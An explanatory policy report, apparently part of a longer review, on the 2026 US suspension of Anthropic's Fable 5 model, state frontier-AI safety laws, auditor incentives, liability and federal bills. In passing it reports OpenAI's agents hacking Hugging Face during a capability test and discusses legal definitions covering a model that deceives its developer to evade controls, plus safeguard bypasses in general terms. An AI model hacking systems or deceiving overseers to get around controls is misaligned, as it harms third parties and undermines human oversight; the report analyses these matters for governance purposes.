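Anthropic could suspend Fable without tracking down customers, as FDA inspectors had to do with Massengill's poisonous medicine in 1937, because the model ran on servers that Anthropic and a few cloud companies controlled. The order also depended on Anthropic's willingness to obey. The company publicly disagreed with the order but complied the same evening.

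The models came back in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable returned the next day. According to DW, which cites a letter seen by Reuters, he lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic also promised four kinds of help:

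- officials would get earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards;
- it would tell them quickly about serious ways around those safeguards;
- it would provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- it would work on a voluntary safety standard for the whole industry.

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes Lutnick's conditions as "the price of getting back online". That seems right, although Anthropic had already worked with government testers for nearly two years. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that nobody outside the talks could tell which change had persuaded officials. It also quotes Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". "Approve" is an odd word here, because the government had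 just said it had no power to approve models.

### Two accounts of the danger

The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. The government learned of their report. Officials and Anthropic have since disagreed about how serious the finding was.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side as told by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the fault or withdraw the model. He said the government issued the order reluctantly, as a last resort, against a company that had put a consumer product ahead of safety.

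Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that another official gave Axios a broader reason, which was that Fable had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. This is a better argument for a delay than the single bypass. If government computers were unprepared for a model as capable as Fable, fixing one bypass would not have helped much, because somebody would eventually have found another way around its safeguards.

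Anthropic called the bypass narrow and the findings minor. On the night of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a small number of simple flaws that experts already knew about and that other public models could find without any bypass. After two weeks of testing, the company added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But all eight other models Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7.

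If those tests are right, attackers could immediately get elsewhere anything the order denied them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but it named the models it had tested, while the government published no evidence for its view. Anthropic also reported that CAISI, part of Lutnick's department, had tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

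The tests cannot show how worried officials should have been about the next bypass. Anthropic distinguishes a minor bypass, which gets past an overcautious filter, from a "universal" one, which unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. By 30 June nobody had reported a universal bypass of Fable, but the company admits that someone will probably find one in future and that no developer can currently rule this out. Banning every model with an imperfect filter would therefore mean banning all of them, as Anthropic complained, but waiting for a universal bypass might mean acting too late.

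What officials lacked was a scale between those extremes. Anthropic has since started to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on four questions:

1. How far does it take the attacker beyond what existing tools can do?
2. For how many kinds of attack does it work?
3. How much skill and effort does it take to turn the result into a real attack?
4. How easily can other people find or copy the method?

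Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score close to zero on the first question and low on the second. The scale would be more convincing if someone other than the developers applied it, since a company will rarely want to give its own product a high score.

The bypass may not have been the real reason for the suspension. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Michael Froman, who heads the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, lists two other explanations that were circulating at the time. One was that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecoms company without the White House's permission. The other was that the administration was continuing an older quarrel with Anthropic.

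### The Pentagon's boycott

That quarrel was about limits Anthropic had placed on its own product. The Defense Department (which now also calls itself the Department of War) began using Claude in March 2025 and six months later demanded it for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to a court filing described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. In March 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two separate procurement laws, and defence contractors could no longer use its technology in their work for the department.

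Here the state used its power as a customer but went further by telling its other suppliers what not to use. Anthropic could still sell Claude to everyone else.

Judges have disagreed about whether this was lawful. On 27 August a federal court in California struck down the designation under the first law, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and found that the department had violated the company's right to free speech. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that this law covers manipulation by "any person", and that the majority thought Claude's training could restrict military operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery. The department had skipped steps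 the law required before a designation, but the majority considered that harmless.

In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that had favoured the government.

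The quarrel makes it hard to accept the stated reason for the Fable order without question. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities, and that Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. This doesn't show that Lutnick acted out of spite, since a government can dislike a company whose product really is dangerous. But officials suspended the model in June because Anthropic had not restricted it enough, after punishing the company in March for restricting its model too much. Froman observes that in both cases the government wanted to make the decision itself.

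### Is a chatbot's answer an export?

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which is allowed under the Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department's rules on goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. Officials normally control a technology by publishing a rule, but an "is informed" letter lets them tell one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop companies from sending chips and chip-making equipment to certain customers in China. It had never before applied one to every foreign national in the world.

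Rozenshtein, who teaches law at the University of Minnesota, considered the legal framework "facially plausible", though he had to guess which provisions Lutnick had used because he wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, called the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". Rozenshtein shared the essay's doubt that an ordinary user's access to a chatbot was an export.

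Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, covers exports for military intelligence by users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. It might justify forbidding Anthropic to serve a Chinese spy agency, but it is a poor basis for cutting off civilians in France. Lutnick did not explain in the letter how Fable would help anyone's military intelligence.

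The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817, allows "interim controls" on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A frontier model fits that description much better, and the customer does not have to be a spy. However, the provision is part of an export-control statute, so the government still has to show that Anthropic was exporting something.

American law treats some transfers of technology inside the country as exports. If an engineer in Texas gives a controlled chip design to a Chinese colleague, the law regards her as having sent it to China. Lawyers call this a *deemed export*. It requires a *release* of the technology, which normally means that the other person receives or can examine it. This rule is difficult to apply to a hosted model like Fable, because users type questions and get answers without seeing the model's weights, design or source code.

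| Who does what | Is it an export? |
|---|---|
| A Canadian engineer at Anthropic in San Francisco works directly with the weights | Probably, as a deemed export |
| A Canadian student in Chicago asks Fable a question | Doubtful, because she never receives the technology |
| A lawyer in Toronto asks the same question | Doubtful, because officials have traditionally treated online software as a service |
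| An American in Chicago asks it | No, although he lost access too |

The legal basis for the control was therefore strongest for Anthropic's own foreign staff, but applying it to them may have done the most damage. Rozenshtein points out that they included some of the people the company needed to fix the fault.

The government has two ways to argue that a model's answers count as a release of its technology. The first is based on *distillation*, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of doing this, so the government could argue that access gives away the technology bit by bit. The essay in Harvard Law Review responds with an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers write software in *source code*, but computers run it as *object code*, which people mostly cannot read.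 An expert can sometimes work back from object code to something like the source, yet the regulations do not treat handing object code to a foreigner in America as a deemed export. If the risk of someone recovering the source doesn't make that a release, it is hard to see why the risk of distillation should make a model's answers one.

The analogy is good but imperfect, since a rival can copy much of a model's ability without reconstructing its code. Still, distillation requires asking the model an enormous number of questions. That risk could justify limits on bulk access or on certain laboratories, but it hardly justifies banning the student in Chicago.

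The other argument is that some of the models' answers are controlled technology. The regulations define technology broadly, as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for a serious cyberattack might qualify. Rozenshtein takes this idea seriously. But the letter required a licence for the models as a whole and did not mention particular answers. Officials would have to argue that Anthropic's filters were so unreliable that only a total ban could block the dangerous answers, and that argument depends on the disputed facts about the bypass.

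Congress has also acted as though existing law has a gap. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use American technology over the internet. The vote somewhat weakens the government's case, though it does not prove that the department lacked the power, because legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt.

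Anthropic might also have relied on an exception for software that is already widely available (15 C.F.R. § 734.7). The Harvard essay considers this defence plausible, but it looks weaker than the argument about release, because the public could use Fable but could not download it. Anthropic would find it hard to argue in the same case both that its customers never receive the model and that it has published the model.

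### Other laws the government might have used

The Commerce Department could have put advanced models on its public list of controlled items. The Biden administration had created a category for model weights in its AI Diffusion Rule, but the Trump administration withdrew that rule in May 2025, saying it stifled innovation. Even a new listing for weights would have had little effect on people who use a model through a website.

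Sanctions law reaches further in one respect, because the International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president restrict many kinds of transaction with foreigners. American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the Act protects trade in "informational materials" such as books and films, and a chatbot's answers are arguably such materials. The Treasury, which administers sanctions, also has no equivalent of a private "is informed" letter.

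A third possibility was Executive Order 13873, which deals with threats from foreign adversaries to American communications technology, but it would have fitted even less well. Trump issued it to keep dangerous foreign equipment out of the United States, so it concerns imports. It also requires officials to identify particular adversaries, and Canada would be unlikely to be one of them.

All these laws govern trade across borders. Transformer argues that officials also wanted to stop Americans from using Fable, and chose export control knowing that Anthropic could comply only by shutting the model down. The official who wanted it "locked down" lends that some support. If so, the government used a power over foreigners to get a domestic recall that it had no clear power to order.

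### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion, an American customer of Anthropic that makes software for trial lawyers, sued over the order in Washington on 23 June, in *Legion Legaltech v. United States*. It had built its product with Fable and employed Canadian programmers in Canada. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes Legion's claim that it had "lost the latest tool at the center of its development instantaneously", and that it could never catch up in such a fast-moving business. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports Legion's argument that the order went beyond the export-control statute. Legion also argued that Fable's answers were protected informational materials.

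A week later Lutnick withdrew the order, and Legion dropped its claims, as *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July. The case therefore settled no legal questions.

That outcome favours the government. The Fable order lasted 18 days, which is enough time to hurt a company badly but usually not enough for a court to reach a final judgment. A developer that gets a similar letter next year will have to obey it or risk criminal penalties with only a blog essay and an untested complaint to support its case.

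### Costs and benefits

The clearest benefit was a new classifier, trained by Anthropic, that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The order produced this improvement if Sacks is right that the company had refused to act. But Anthropic says the technique revealed nothing special, and if so, the improvement is small and the company could have made it while Fable stayed on sale.

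The filter also made the product slightly worse. Anthropic admits that the filter flags harmless requests more often in routine coding, and Fable passes those requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. If a programmer sends 300 requests a week and the filter wrongly flags one in a hundred, three of her answers each week come from a weaker model than the one she pays for.

For two weeks, the order also kept Glasswing partners from using Mythos 5 to search their own systems for flaws, while attackers could still use every other model on the market. This was a strange result for a measure meant to protect computer systems, and it is probably why officials restored access to Mythos first.

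The suspension may have done the most damage abroad. Froman argues that foreign companies now have to choose between American models that they could lose overnight and less capable alternatives, many of them open-weight models from China. The United States had been urging its allies to build on American technology. A German hospital that plans to run its records on Claude for ten years has good reason to want a second supplier. Nobody has yet measured how many customers left, and since Fable came back quickly, most may have decided that the risk was tolerable.

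In Hayek's terms, Lutnick gave one company a command about two products rather than a rule that other developers could have followed. He could define the products just by naming them, but the command left GPT-5.5 on sale even though, by Anthropic's account, it could do everything described in the Amazon report.

### GPT-5.6 and the question of licensing

OpenAI had planned to open its GPT-5.6 models to everyone on 26 June, but the government requested, without ordering, a more limited release. OpenAI began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes chief executive Sam Altman calling this "bad news" and saying OpenAI was working with the government to reach a general release as fast as it could. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given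 the "green light".

Some commentators, including the left-leaning Center for American Progress, concluded that the United States now effectively licensed frontier models. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches the same conclusion, which its author had predicted when Trump signed the June order. The administration denies it, and in mid-July a White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases. In the same report, two people familiar with the matter said the administration had begun to dictate which companies get early access to new models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)).

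Both can be right in a narrow sense. No law requires a developer to ask first, and the disclaimer in the June order limits only that order's own section on frontier models, so the Fable letter did not violate it. But a request puts a lot of pressure on a company when it comes from a government that switched off a competitor's best product two weeks earlier. OpenAI had some reasons for caution and already ran a limited-access programme for its cybersecurity model, called Daybreak. But Altman's complaint makes it fairly clear that the company would have released GPT-5.6 more widely if officials had said nothing.

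The administration finished the promised framework in early August but did not publish it, and it was still secret in October. Most of what outsiders know comes from leaks to Axios. Blaze Media's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) relays that the framework covers only closed models with abilities that could threaten national security, exempts open-source models, and sets a 30-day review. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Conner (2026) asked which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether a developer may still share its model with foreign governments during the review.

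There is good reason to keep the questions in the hacking test secret, since a developer that knew them could train its model to look harmless, and publishing them might give attackers ideas. But that doesn't justify hiding the procedure, the deadlines or the grounds for refusal. A drug company knows what evidence the FDA wants, and even in China a start-up can look up the pass marks for its chatbot.

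An unpublished procedure is also easy to abuse. Officials who help choose the trusted partners can give some companies a month's head start over their competitors, the kind of advantage Stigler thought industries seek from the state. Conner imagines a president who lets his own party use a new model before an election and keeps it from the other party. When Trump signed the order, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned that officials could use the arrangement against companies that had quarrelled with the administration. No one has shown that either has happened, though Anthropic's treatment in the spring makes Londoño's fear reasonable.

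Many people who objected to the Fable order want the government to have this kind of power. A few days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that officials should be able to block a model if outside assessment shows unacceptable risks, and that the process should include protection against favouritism. Rozenshtein and Froman want Congress to write the framework, and members have since introduced bills that would create an emergency power.

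The administration has preferred agreements. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it gave officials no new power to take a model off the market. To stop another release that a company refuses to delay, they may well have to send another letter like the one Anthropic received in June, and defend it in court if the company sues.

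## American state laws: safety duties, paid auditors and liability

No American state could have switched off Fable in June 2026. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, but these mainly require developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. Illinois will also require them to hire an auditor every year. People harmed by a chatbot must rely mostly on ordinary liability law, and several families have sued.

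### Three versions of one law

All three laws deal with *catastrophic risk*. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert help with a weapon such as a virus or nerve agent, committing a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, use nearly the same words. The Illinois Senate voted 52 to 5 for the bill and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

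| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations | The same | The same |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
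| Publish a report with each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Statement on file before operating | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York |
| Can the state stop a release because the model is dangerous? | No | No | No |

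Each developer writes its own framework, and no official has to approve it. The framework explains how the developer decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger and how it protects the weights. The law then requires the developer to follow its framework. If a developer promises not to release a model that can guide a novice through making a virus, and then releases one, the attorney general can sue for a penalty. But the developer may change the promise before the release, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of the change.

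The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with revenue of $40 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be roughly a thousand times larger.

New York and Illinois forbid large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement mainly covers the company's owners, offices and contact people. Unlike China's filing system, it involves no test of the model. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

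The duty to report incidents is also narrower than it looks. California's law was in force when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but the attack may not have counted as a "critical safety incident". Three of the law's four definitions require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the fourth definition applied.

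On another point, the laws are stricter than Anthropic would have liked in its dispute over Fable. They do not count the risk from information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form, unless the only other source is another foundation model. Anthropic could have defended itself by showing that the information was in a textbook, but not by showing that Kimi K2.7 also provided it.

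New York nearly gained the power to stop releases. The original bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), prohibited developers from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" and would have let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but negotiated amendments, and the final version of March 2026 dropped the prohibition. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what the original bill had set, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and later ones $3 million each instead of $30 million.

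The lost power to block a model might have been hard to use. The chemicals statute also uses the phrase "unreasonable risk", and the EPA spent ten years trying to regulate asbestos under it, then lost in court. New York would have had to prove such a risk for a product with no agreed test. Still, a developer that knew a judge might block its model would have had a reason to delay a doubtful release, whereas a $1 million penalty gives it very little reason to.

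Congress could displace all three laws, and Illinois and New York already let a developer meet some duties by following equivalent federal rules.

### A law that creates customers

From January 2028, every large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor each year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that no other state requires this. The auditor must have experience working with experts on frontier-model safety, and the developer must show the auditor all the material reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted documents. The developer may insist that auditors read these on its premises and take no notes. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary.

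Some developers already pay outsiders to test their models, but they can stop whenever they like. Illinois law will create demand for auditors by requiring developers to hire them, much as company law does for accountants. The auditor will check only whether the developer has obeyed the act, which includes following the developer's own framework. If that framework sets a lax limit, even a perfect audit will test the developer against that limit.

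California has legislated on the supply of auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in 2026, CIO Dive reported. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, with standards for independence and integrity. SB 813 sets up "independent verification organizations", which will assess AI models under a state agency's supervision. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary, so developers don't have to use these organizations.

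These laws borrow from an older and more ambitious idea. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that governments are too slow and short of expertise to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves answer to nobody. They proposed a market in regulation itself:

1. The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents for self-driving cars.
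2. Private organisations apply for a licence to regulate, and have to show that their methods can achieve those outcomes.
3. Every AI company must buy regulation from one of them, but it can choose which.
4. The private regulator writes the detailed rules, tests the company's products and enforces its rules.
5. The government checks the results and takes away the licence of a regulator that fails.

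Competition is supposed to encourage private regulators to invent cheaper and better tests, but it could also encourage them to be lenient with the developers who pay them. Suppose one regulator charges $5 million and tests a model for three months, while another charges $1 million and takes a week. Most developers will choose the second unless the government catches it doing a bad job. Officials can spot bad regulation of cars by counting crashes. Spotting it would be much harder for rare catastrophes, because a careless regulator's record looks as clean as a careful one's until the disaster happens.

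The enacted laws contain separate parts of this design. Illinois requires companies to hire auditors, but it doesn't license the auditors, and it lets each developer set its own targets. California will certify auditors by January 2028 but hasn't required anyone to hire them. No state has yet set the required outcomes, and the rest of the design depends on them. According to California State Assembly analysts, an earlier version of SB 813 went a little further in that direction by having a state commission write minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards for best practice.

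### Who chooses the auditor

Illinois forbids developers from making an auditor's fee depend on the audit's result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor that reports serious failures will receive this year's fee but may lose next year's contract. This risk is greater in a market with few customers, since an auditor with only two clients of similar size would lose about half its income if one left.

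Auditors may need computing resources from developers as well as money. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, used about $400,000 worth of computing credits when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI supplied the credits free, and METR used them on a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. An investigator who depends on the company's help is in an awkward position, though this doesn't show that METR went easy on OpenAI.

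The best evidence on this problem comes from factories. In the western Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants have to hire private auditors, who measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment there with 473 plants, which they described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). About half the plants kept the old system, in which each chose and paid its own auditor. For the rest, the economists and the regulator made four changes:

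- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a fixed rate high enough to cover an honest audit.
- Independent engineers went back to some plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, when the true figure was 59 per cent. A suspicious number of readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant had complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were honest only under the new one, so the incentives were the main problem.

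The plants also cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average. A standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary between plants. Most of the drop came from the worst polluters, which were most at risk of action by the regulator once it had honest reports. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment for its ordinary audits.

Because the economists made the changes at the same time, the experiment cannot show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. It does show that auditors don't have to be unusually virtuous to report honestly. Illinois lets audited companies choose their auditors, which was the feature that worked worst in Gujarat. Legislators could fix this fairly easily. The state already charges each large developer a share of the cost of running the law, so it could collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors itself.

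Copying the repeat measurements would be harder. An engineer can check a chimney reading by measuring again with a second probe, but two honest AI auditors may disagree about whether a company took its own safety plan seriously. Random assignment also needs a pool of competent auditors with no ties to the developer, and few people outside the leading companies have worked on the safety of their strongest models. A developer might reasonably worry about being assigned an auditor that advises one of its rivals. But it is even harder to expect honest judgements from an auditor that wants the developer's business next year, so these problems are reasons to train more auditors and pay them well.

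For better audits to work, a regulator must also be willing to act on them. Gujarat could shut down a plant, while the penalty Illinois can seek is too small to matter much to the largest developers.

### Putting a price on harm

Liability builds the cost of injuries into a product's price. Suppose a chatbot costs $10 a month per user to run, and each month it injures one user in a million so badly that fair compensation would be $5 million. The expected harm is $5 per user each month. If the company has to pay for that harm, its monthly cost per user rises to $15, and a safeguard that halves the risk is worth buying at $2 because it saves $2.50. But if only one victim in five gets compensation, the safeguard saves the company 50 cents, and the company won't buy it.

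So the price depends on how often victims win in court. None of the three frontier laws gives them a new right to sue, but all three leave existing remedies in place. A published audit could help a victim prove that a developer knew about a weakness, which gives the developer another reason to prefer a lenient auditor.

The first important ruling came in a case against Character.AI, a company whose users talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued it in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. She also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders. One of her main claims was that Character.AI was a defective product. In many American states, someone injured by a defective product need not prove that the maker was careless, so it matters a great deal whether a chatbot counts as a product.

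Courts developed product liability law for things like cars and bottles, and they have mostly refused to extend it to ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people picked mushrooms using an encyclopedia, ate a poisonous kind and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product, although it suggested that faulty software might be one.

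In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando applied a similar distinction in a case against Character.AI and Google. She allowed claims about defects in the Character.AI app's design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The companies argued that the constitution protected the chatbot's words as speech, but she was not prepared to accept this so early in the case. In January 2026 they agreed to settle the case and several others brought by other families, on undisclosed terms. Conway's ruling is influential but weak as a precedent, because it was preliminary and no appeals court reviewed it.

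Her distinction will be hard to apply to frontier models. If a chatbot explains how to make a nerve agent, a victim's lawyer will argue that the design lacked a filter, and the company's lawyer will argue that the claim is about information, as the mushroom claim was. The EU's new liability directive counts software as a product but leaves much the same question open.

OpenAI faces a larger group of cases. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine sued the company in San Francisco. Raine, who was 16, had killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but the conversations continued. OpenAI replied that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. Seven more suits followed in November, four of them over suicides. In December the estate of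 Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, claiming that ChatGPT had fed the paranoid delusions of the son who killed her. Her case is the closest to the usual fears about frontier models, because she was not the user.

These plaintiffs have unusually good evidence of what the product did, because the chat logs record every word. It is harder to prove that those words caused a death, particularly when the user was already ill. Courts have also rejected some claims against chatbot makers. In May 2025 a Georgia judge dismissed a defamation suit by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement. The journalist who received the answer did not believe it, and OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT made mistakes.

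Copyright owners have had more success. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a claim by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. American copyright law sets damages for each work, so an author with a registered copyright does not have to prove how much she lost, while a grieving family does. How much a company has to pay for a harm therefore depends on the rules of proof as well as how bad the harm is.

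Lawsuits have led companies to change their products even without a verdict. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued. In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. This was its main product, and the company withdrew it from minors before any court had found it defective. Legislators and regulators were also pressing both companies at the time, so the lawsuits were only part of the cause.

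California has since made such suits easier. Its law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and lets people injured by a breach of its safety rules sue the operator for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Another statute, AB 316, stops a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system acted autonomously.

Liability protects least against the largest harms. Suppose a company worth $50 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, so society would gain from any precaution that removed the risk for less than that. But the company can lose only $50 billion, so its own expected loss is $50 million a year, and owners who cared only about money would spend no more than that on prevention. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this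 problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Limited liability makes it worse by protecting the shareholders' other wealth.

Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy, and it works well for cars. An insurer that pays for accidents will charge careless companies more, which restores some of the incentive to take care. But insurers can also go bankrupt, and they dislike risks they cannot estimate. In late 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from their policies.

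In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a disaster, courts should add punitive damages for the disaster that didn't happen. The company would then pay before a catastrophe left it unable to. This would improve its incentives, but only if a suitable near miss came first. A jury would also have to put a figure on a risk that experts cannot agree about.

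## Bills in Congress to halt or ban a frontier model

Several bills in Congress would let federal officials stop the release of a frontier model, and one would permanently ban the most capable AI systems. None had become law by the start of December 2026. The three state laws on frontier models don't let officials stop a release, and liability compensates victims after an injury.

### The FRONTIER Act

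Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Richer developers have more duties:

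| Developer | Test, over the previous 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | None beyond the training threshold | Publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an auditor every year |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

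Unlike an Illinois auditor, the verifier judges whether the developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a developer can't pass just by following a lax framework of its own. The government licenses verifiers and can revoke a licence if the models they approved turn out to be too dangerous. But the developer hires the verifier, and victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct.

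The duty to report incidents is also broader than California's. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that three of its four kinds of reportable incident require no harm. One is "loss of control" of a model, so a developer would probably have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

Under section 8, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The procedure has four stages:

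1. *Provisional order.* The Secretary makes a preliminary judgement that the risk exists. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too close. The order lasts at most 45 days.
2. *Hearing.* The developer has 10 days to request one, and the Secretary must then decide within 30 days. The Secretary has to share the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it.
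3. *Final order.* This requires a written finding of the facts and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding.
4. *Court.* A federal court in Washington can overturn a final order if it is unlawful or "arbitrary" and "capricious". The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

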